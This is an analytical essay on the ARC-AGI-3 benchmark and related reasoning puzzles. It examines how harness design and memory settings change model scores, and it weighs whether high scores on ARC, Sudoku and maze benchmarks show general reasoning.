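ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the demonstrations with games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games have six to ten levels each and offer up to seven actions. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or what counts as winning. *Memento 3* (2026) notes that in the last level of one game, the player can see only the area nearby.

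In ARC-AGI-2, the solver can work out what colours and positions mean from finished examples, but in an ARC-AGI-3 game it has to find out by acting. A red square might be the player's piece, a wall or a switch, and the solver has to press a key and see which cells change to tell which it is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the four abilities that the games test as exploration, modelling, setting goals and planning.

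The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, *Memento 3* gives the formula

*e* = min{1.15, (*h* / *a*)²}

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the agent's number of actions. If the baseline is 40 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 1, and one that takes 80 scores 0.25. An agent that takes 30 would score 1.78 without the cap and gets 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero.

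*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* explains that later levels count for more because each level is weighted by its number. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. At the human pace, an agent that finishes only the first level earns 1/21 of the points, or about 5%, and one that finishes all but the last earns 15/21, or about 71%.

Squaring makes the scores hard to interpret. A result of 50% could mean that an agent finished every level with 41% more actions than the baseline, or that it played some levels perfectly and never finished the others. The formula counts only actions in the game, so an agent can think for any length of time between them without losing points. ARC Prize therefore reports the cost separately.

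In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so 100% does not represent an average person's performance. Someone who completed every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all the games is about what the testers managed as a group, as is the human panel's 100% on ARC-AGI-2.

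### How much the harness matters

At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their failures to three recurring reasoning errors. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's researchers attributed much of its difficulty to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory.

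The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit is about 42 screens.

OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record became too long, summarised it instead of losing the beginning, a method called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its own interface works best. But human players also remember their plans between moves, so the new settings make the comparison with people fairer.

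*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema that makes the model write the game's rules as a program. Schema compares the program's predictions with everything that has happened so far and has the model correct the program when they don't match. It then plans moves by running the program instead of playing the game. With Schema, the same GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games.

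| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Sol's weights were the same in all three rows. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues took every game that scored below 80, replayed it at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. They could also try out their design on publicly available games. But neither advantage seems large enough to account for 57 points.

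In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
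| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,100 | about $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $40,700 | about $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,300 | about $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,100 | about $17,300 |

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score by 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. The extra effort evidently helps the model reconstruct the game at each move, which it doesn't need to do with the adapter because it remembers the game. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished in fewer moves and ARC Prize called the model less often.

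Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This is odd if the adapter helps mainly by preserving private reasoning, since there should be little to preserve at that setting. Perhaps the unbroken record of moves and Astra's visible answers were enough.

Constantin also objects to a comparison that spread widely after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra got that score with the adapter, while Sol was run on the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

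That is still an eightfold increase with the harness unchanged, so Constantin's headline goes too far. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones. Both the model and the harness mattered, and Astra seems to depend less on the harness. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, which is roughly what Schema forces a model to do. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

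### The scores of December 2026 and ARC-AGI-4

GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, was the first model to reach 100%, a result that TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) says ARC Prize confirmed. Faisal gives the latest scores for both harnesses:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
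| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini is 2.5 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter and more than 20 points behind without one. Claude leads both when no adapter is used, which may be partly because it writes better notes to itself. A shared harness, though meant to make models comparable, favours those that happen to work well with it. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models any more.

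Memory also mattered in the offline competition. Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 try a few moves at a time and write what they learn into files, including confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The files remain available when the model's context fills up and a new one begins. The system does not adjust the model's weights to the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place among the research papers with a method that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did and lets the model search it with code.

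An open model on one processor scored in the same range as the best commercial models with the standard harness. This suggests that an agent that manages its own memory well can make up for much of its model's weakness. The hidden games may have differed between the tests, so the scores don't show that the open model is as good as the commercial ones.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea and not just applying known ones. 2026 was the last year of ARC-AGI-2 as an official competition.

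### Language models on Sudoku and mazes

Wang and colleagues published the best-known scores of language models on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard in June 2025. They reported that OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's R1 solved none of the puzzles in either benchmark. These models wrote out their reasoning as text, without running any code.

The limit on how much text the models could write was probably part of the problem. Claude 3.7 had about 8,000 tokens for its reasoning. A good solving program has to take back 22 guesses on an average Sudoku-Extreme puzzle. If Claude had searched the same way, it would have had about 350 tokens for each guess and its consequences, in a grid with more than 50 blanks. In the mazes, the model had to write out all 900 cells without a mistake.

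Those zeros are now mainly of historical interest, because both benchmarks are easy for a model that can run code. A computer can work through twenty-two wrong guesses in a tiny fraction of a second, and a Sudoku solver or a breadth-first search takes a few dozen lines that appear in many textbooks. On Maze-Hard, though, the program would also have to match the stored tie-breaking order. Frieder's agents have a much harder task, since they must discover a puzzle's rules before they can write a program to solve it.

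Few scores are available for late-2026 models working without tools. Such scores are more informative than scores with tools, because the model has to do the whole search itself. The strongest models should score far above zero because they can reason for much longer, but progress on ARC isn't enough to estimate their scores precisely.

Sudoku-Bench, which Seely and colleagues at Sakana AI introduced in May 2025, makes it harder to rely on a ready-made solver. Its puzzles add unusual rules to Sudoku, such as requiring digits to increase along a line drawn across the grid. Each puzzle combines rules in its own way, so a solver has to understand the instructions and find a starting point that may not resemble anything in ordinary Sudoku. Without tools, the language models of the time solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles. All the models in the tables above from GPT-5.2 onwards are newer than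 that result. With tools, the difficulty is mainly in translating the rules into code, since a general search program can then solve the puzzle.

Rules of this kind also make the order of the digits matter, while in ordinary Sudoku the digits are interchangeable labels. If digits must increase along a line, a 3 has to come before a 7, and swapping the two throughout the puzzle would break the rule. A network like SE-RRM, which treats all digits alike, could not solve such puzzles without extra information about the digits' order, but a language model has already learned that 3 is less than 7.

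## Whether success shows general reasoning

Some systems now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and others above 99% on Sudoku-Extreme. What those scores show depends on the benchmarks' construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests, because nobody can observe intelligence directly. They check whether scores on a test correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and weakly with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). They also ask whether someone who lacks the ability could still score high.

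### Puzzles that a short program can solve

A program with no general ability can get a perfect score on Sudoku-Extreme. The usual method, backtracking, fits into a few lines:

```
def solve(grid):
    cell = next_blank(grid)
    if cell is None:
        return True
    for digit in range(1, 10):
        if allowed(grid, cell, digit):
            grid[cell] = digit
            if solve(grid):
                return True
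            grid[cell] = 0
    return False
```

The function `allowed` checks that the digit is not already in the cell's row, column or block. The program writes the first allowed digit, moves to the next blank, and erases the digit if it later gets stuck. Given enough time, it solves every puzzle in the collection. Breadth-first search likewise solves the mazes, though it may break ties between paths in a different order from the stored solutions. Success on either benchmark is therefore not enough to show general reasoning.

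But HRM and TRM had to learn the rules of Sudoku, and a way of applying them, from 1,000 puzzles with their solutions. For the backtracking program, a person wrote `allowed`, which contains the rules, and chose to search by erasing and trying again. Chollet attributes intelligence to whatever finds the procedure. On his account, the programmer gets the credit for the backtracking program, while at least some of the credit for TRM's skill goes to the way TRM learns.

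This reply is right, but it treats the score as evidence about a learning method. A learning method is general if it works on many kinds of problem, and solving many Sudokus doesn't establish that. The version of TRM that does best on Sudoku solves no mazes. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained one network on four kinds of problem together, it solved no Sudokus and no mazes, although they stopped the training early. People also give the networks some help by supplying a thousand variants of each Sudoku, which in effect show which digits and rows can be exchanged.

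In one respect, the backtracking program is more general than the networks. If a programmer replaces `allowed` with a function that checks whether neighbouring countries have different colours, the same loop can colour maps. TRM, trained on 9×9 Sudokus, could not solve any 4×4 ones. But a person has to change the program, whereas a general reasoner would work out the new puzzle's rules itself.

Pfister and Jud (2025) explain in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* why a score alone can't show whether a solver reasons generally. They define a skill as the ability to reach a specific goal under known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create new skills for previously unknown conditions. When all the conditions are known, either can replace the other. The rules of Sudoku never change, so a correct grid looks the same whether the solver worked out the method or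 was given it.

### Preparation and what it costs

Each ARC task has a new rule, so nobody can write one `allowed` function that works for all of them. Developers can still prepare for ARC tasks in general, but Chollet's formula divides by the solver's priors and experience, so a system that needed more preparation gets less credit for the same score.

Training on a task's demonstrations is the least objectionable kind of preparation, because every test-taker receives them. Recoloured and rotated copies add no information about the task's rule, but they encode the developer's knowledge that colours and directions are mostly interchangeable. That knowledge counts as a prior, just as it would if the developer had built the symmetry into the network.

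Synthetic tasks are the biggest problem. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could produce them in a loop where a model invents and solves tasks, a program verifies the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to them. The model learns all this before it sees a test task, so the training raises *P* in Chollet's formula and lowers the credit the formula gives, but not the benchmark score.

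Pfister and Jud make a similar complaint about the competitions, which limit the computing power used to solve the tasks but ignore how much was used in training beforehand. They go further and treat training as a sign that a system relies on skill rather than intelligence. That seems too strong, because children also need years of experience to acquire some of the core knowledge that ARC assumes, and nobody treats this as a sign that they lack intelligence.

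Since nobody can calculate *P* or *E* for a real system, ARC Prize reports cost per task instead, which shows how much work a system does for each answer. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per task about 38-fold, from $0.81 to about $31. Scores alone would not show that increase.

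Cost per task does not control for preparation, however. Chollet's lookup table, a program that stores all the answers, would cost almost nothing to run, so it would look like the most efficient solver on the leaderboard, but his formula would give it a score of zero. Similarly, if a team spent $1 million on synthetic tasks and training, and its system then solved 120 test tasks at 40 cents each, the leaderboard would show 40 cents per task and leave out more than $8,000 per task in preparation. Charging a language model's entire training to ARC would be just as misleading, because people use the model for many other things.

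How much more a model costs than a person depends on whether the human cost is measured in brain energy or wages. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, uses brain energy and estimates that even the most efficient frontier models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human cognitive effort. The gap is much smaller with wages. ARC Prize's testers solved about 20 ARC-AGI-2 test inputs each, so their pay comes to roughly $11 or $12 per solved input, while Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $13.62 per task in early 2026, when it scored 84.6%.

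Vakde prefers to compare systems by how much they learn from limited data, leaving out language models and anything trained on large amounts of synthetic data. This controls for experience much better, because anyone can inspect the training history of a network trained from scratch on ARC's own tasks. But it excludes nearly all the systems whose general reasoning people argue about.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize decided to list specially prepared systems separately from its official leaderboard. In an experiment that supported this decision, researchers built harnesses around three public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the rest of the public set. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0.0% on another game with or without it. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

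The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones and outnumber them 110 to 25, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. This makes it harder to prepare by studying the public set. But a company could still generate thousands of its own games and train a model on them, and ARC Prize would see only the finished model.

### Trying combinations until one fits

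Soon after o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, Pfister and Jud argued in a paper that the score came from knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence, and that the structure of ARC tasks made this possible. Both worked at Lab42, an institute in Davos that had run two earlier ARC competitions.

They point out that a small, fixed set of grid operations, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring an object, can represent all of core knowledge. Each ARC rule combines some of these operations. Because the demonstrations include correct outputs, a solver can test combinations against them until one fits, before it submits an answer.

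Most problems don't allow this. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who makes a mistake may cause a serious accident. A robot can practise in a simulation, but Pfister and Jud say this works only if somebody already knows the domain well enough to simulate it. They also think deciding how to represent a problem is harder than searching for a solution afterwards. A traveller has to choose time and money as the criteria before comparing routes, whereas the problem in ARC is always to find the simplest rule that turns the inputs into the outputs.

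Trying combinations in this way takes much longer as the rule gets longer. With 100 operations to choose from, there are a million possible sequences of three, which a computer could try in a second. There are 10¹² sequences of six, which would take the same computer more than 11 days for a single task. A system that finds long rules in minutes must therefore be good at choosing which sequences to try. Pfister and Jud allow for this when they mention "guided guessing", but the guidance could involve much of what people call reasoning.

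Two steps of the argument are weak. The first is the claim that o3 tried out predefined operations, which relies on Chollet's description of o3 as searching through possible programs. OpenAI did not publish how o3 worked, and a language model has no ready-made list of grid operations. The second is Pfister and Jud's claim that a rule is correct exactly when it reproduces every demonstration. An unintended rule can also reproduce them all, so a solver still has to judge which rule is the natural one.

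According to The Decoder, ARC Prize has acknowledged that "brute-force search could eventually solve ARC-AGI" with unlimited resources, and that this would not be true intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* lists making the tasks less open to such search as a main goal. The change had a large effect at first. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 competition with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, scored 3% on the new tasks.

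Later results support parts of the objection and weaken others. Case and Danger's program, which combines ready-made operations, solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Those tasks need very little beyond quickly trying combinations, and a larger search might solve more. The best systems of 2026 score about 90%, and at least one of them, Frieder's, also tests candidate programs on the demonstrations. So Pfister and Jud were right that checking answers helps a great deal. But Frieder's agents write new programs for each task instead of choosing from a fixed list, and their hardware is far too limited for exhaustive search.

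In ARC-AGI-3, every action counts, so trial and error lowers the score. The designers also used random play to check that luck would not be enough. They set a limit of one random win in 10,000 attempts, but were more lenient with the opening levels, one of which random play wins once in 355 attempts. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, which rules out large-scale trial and error in the game itself.

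Astra could still try out moves in its reasoning without affecting its score, but it first had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from what it saw. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes this step explicit by requiring the model to write the rules as a program. Pfister and Jud had argued that simulation works only where the conditions are already known. These systems built the simulation themselves after a modest number of moves, which comes close to Pfister and Jud's own definition of intelligence.

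The games are still much more forgiving than a coffee machine. Nothing changes until the player acts, some games have an undo button, and a short program can describe their rules exactly. Pfister and Jud wanted a test with far more variety, in which a system might have to build housing on a simulated Mars and then produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. Success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a system could cope with such varied worlds, or with problems that are hard to simulate.

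### Whether the scores predict anything else

If ARC measures general reasoning, systems that do well on it should also do well on other tests that require reasoning. Researchers usually study such connections with factor analysis. In its simplest form, the score of system *i* on benchmark *k* is

*xᵢₖ* = *λₖgᵢ* + *εᵢₖ*

Here *gᵢ* is the system's general ability, *λₖ* is the benchmark's loading (how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability), and *εᵢₖ* is everything else. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this model with the assumption that every benchmark measures a separate ability and none of them correlate.

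For language models, the evidence is clearly against completely separate abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 among eight benchmarks. It also found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, so the general factor does not explain performance on all tests equally well.

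One of those eight benchmarks, ARC, is almost certainly the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Published correlations for ARC-AGI itself are hard to find.

ARC-AGI scores very probably do correlate with other scores among language models, because newer models are better at nearly everything. For the same reason, a simple correlation would prove little. Let *x* be a model's ARC-AGI score, *y* its score on a programming test and *t* its release date. The correlation that remains after allowing for the date is

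*r*(*x*, *y* | *t*) = [*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *t*) *r*(*y*, *t*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*x*, *t*)²)(1 − *r*(*y*, *t*)²)]

Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.8 and each correlates with the date at 0.9. The partial correlation formula then gives (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05, so almost no correlation remains after controlling for the date.

A useful study would also need to compare ARC-AGI with tests it should not resemble. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found strong correlations within groups of similar ones, but weak or negative correlations between tests of capability and tests of safety. It also checked individual questions, by measuring how much assuming two separate abilities instead of one improved predictions of a model's answers. Chollet says ARC tests adaptation to new problems, not stored knowledge. That claim would be doubtful if ARC-AGI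 scores correlated as strongly with scores on a general knowledge quiz as with scores on unfamiliar puzzles.

Any correlation would also hold only for the kind of system studied. TRM scores 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, but unlike a language model with the same score, it can't write letters or translate Spanish. An ARC score might be a decent guide to a language model's other abilities, but it is no guide to those of a network trained only on ARC.

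*ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to show precisely when frontier systems began to reason, in late 2024, and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 accompanied the arrival of useful coding agents in 2025. The timing fits, but Chollet and colleagues note that reasoning systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved every problem in a major programming contest. So ARC was one of several signs of the same advance, and two episodes are too few to show that it predicts advances better than the others do.

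In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to conflict with other evidence of its ability. According to OpenAI, Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, but it scored only 7.8% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. The launch paper had ruled out the format of the programming interface as a limiting factor. Two memory settings in that interface then tripled Sol's score on the public games, which suggests that a low score can be as misleading about reasoning as a high one.

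A test that resembles the work a model will do may be a better practical guide than a general test. *One Capability or Many?* reports that, across ten models, benchmarks built around particular occupations predicted scores on GDPval, a test of professional work tasks, as well as or better than general benchmarks in most comparisons.

For small networks, transfer is more informative than correlation. Researchers could train a network on Sudoku, then count how many examples it needs to learn another constraint puzzle, such as map colouring. If it had learned something general about constraints, it should need fewer than a network that starts from random weights. The available evidence comes from tests much closer to the training puzzles. SE-RRM solved most 4×4 Sudokus after training on 9×9 ones, and HRM did better on ARC-AGI-1 when its training included other tasks. These results show only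 some transfer between similar puzzles.

Case and Danger also applied their method outside grid puzzles, where a version of their program rediscovered differential equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse and noisy data. This version used the same method but nothing learned from ARC. The result is still better evidence of generality than a few more points on ARC would be, and it comes from a program that solves fewer than one in seven ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

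### A gap that moves

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not say that a perfect score on any one version of ARC-AGI would amount to AGI. The series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". In December 2024, Chollet said the gap will have closed when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

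There are good reasons to keep changing the test. Once most systems score near 100%, it can't distinguish them, and by then people will have studied its tasks for years. *One Capability or Many?* cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. Each new version of ARC also corrected known faults, such as tasks that brute-force search could solve. Even Pfister and Jud, who think ARC's format is unsuitable, expect that any test of AGI will have to change as AI develops.

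The drawback is that the way tasks are chosen helps produce the gap. If two equally able solvers, A and B, each independently solve 70% of all possible tasks, A will solve and B will fail 21% of them. A test made only of those tasks would show A at 100% and B at zero. ARC Prize's selection is less extreme, but it keeps only tasks that people have solved, and for ARC-AGI-2 it targeted difficulties that AI systems were known to have. A low machine score at launch is therefore partly a result of the design.

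Vahdati and colleagues report that scores fall by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system, and conclude that all of them have a fundamental weakness in combining rules. They overlook that the designers made the second version harder on purpose, and that average people also do worse on it. Some of the drops in the survey's own figures are also smaller than it reports. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 93.0% to 68.8%, a factor of about 1.4, and Gemini 3 Deep Think fell from over 96% to 84.6%, a factor of about 1.1.

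Solving benchmarks can't prove that no task remains that is easy for people and hard for AI, because somebody may still find one, and a single example is enough to prove that such tasks exist. Someone who wants to deny that AI has reached general intelligence can therefore always wait for the next version of a benchmark.

Claims about a particular version are easy to refute, though. ARC Prize said in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean matching human efficiency, on average, on private games that the system had never seen. Less than six months after the launch, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with an adapter. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years. If each new version is beaten faster than the one before, tasks of the kind Chollet described must be getting harder to find, which is some evidence that the gap is closing. Part of the speed may come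 from companies putting more effort into the benchmark.

ARC Prize's broader conclusions from the gap are harder to test. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* stated that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. By December, according to Faisal, ARC Prize was citing AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations as products of the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. It described these as problems that AI can work through once someone has stated them formally, and it is designing ARC-AGI-4 to test the invention of new ideas. This position is more precise about what AI lacks, though critics could call it a retreat.

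Researchers disagree about how much a high score means. According to The Decoder's summary in late 2025, Chollet sees solving ARC as a necessary step towards AGI, but not as AGI itself. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* reported that he still considered AI models limited in novel situations. Case and Danger say that ARC was only ever meant to detect a bare minimum of fluid intelligence. They compare the first version to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits used as an elementary test of image recognition.

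The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has focused on how systems get their answers. Beger and colleagues' study, which she co-wrote, found that accuracy on text versions of the puzzles can overstate humanlike abstraction, while accuracy on images can understate it. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, but its point holds however high the scores are, because a system that scores 100% could still be using rules that no person would choose.

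If ARC-AGI-4 tests invention with tasks that most ordinary people also find hard, a low machine score will no longer show the gap Chollet described between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI.
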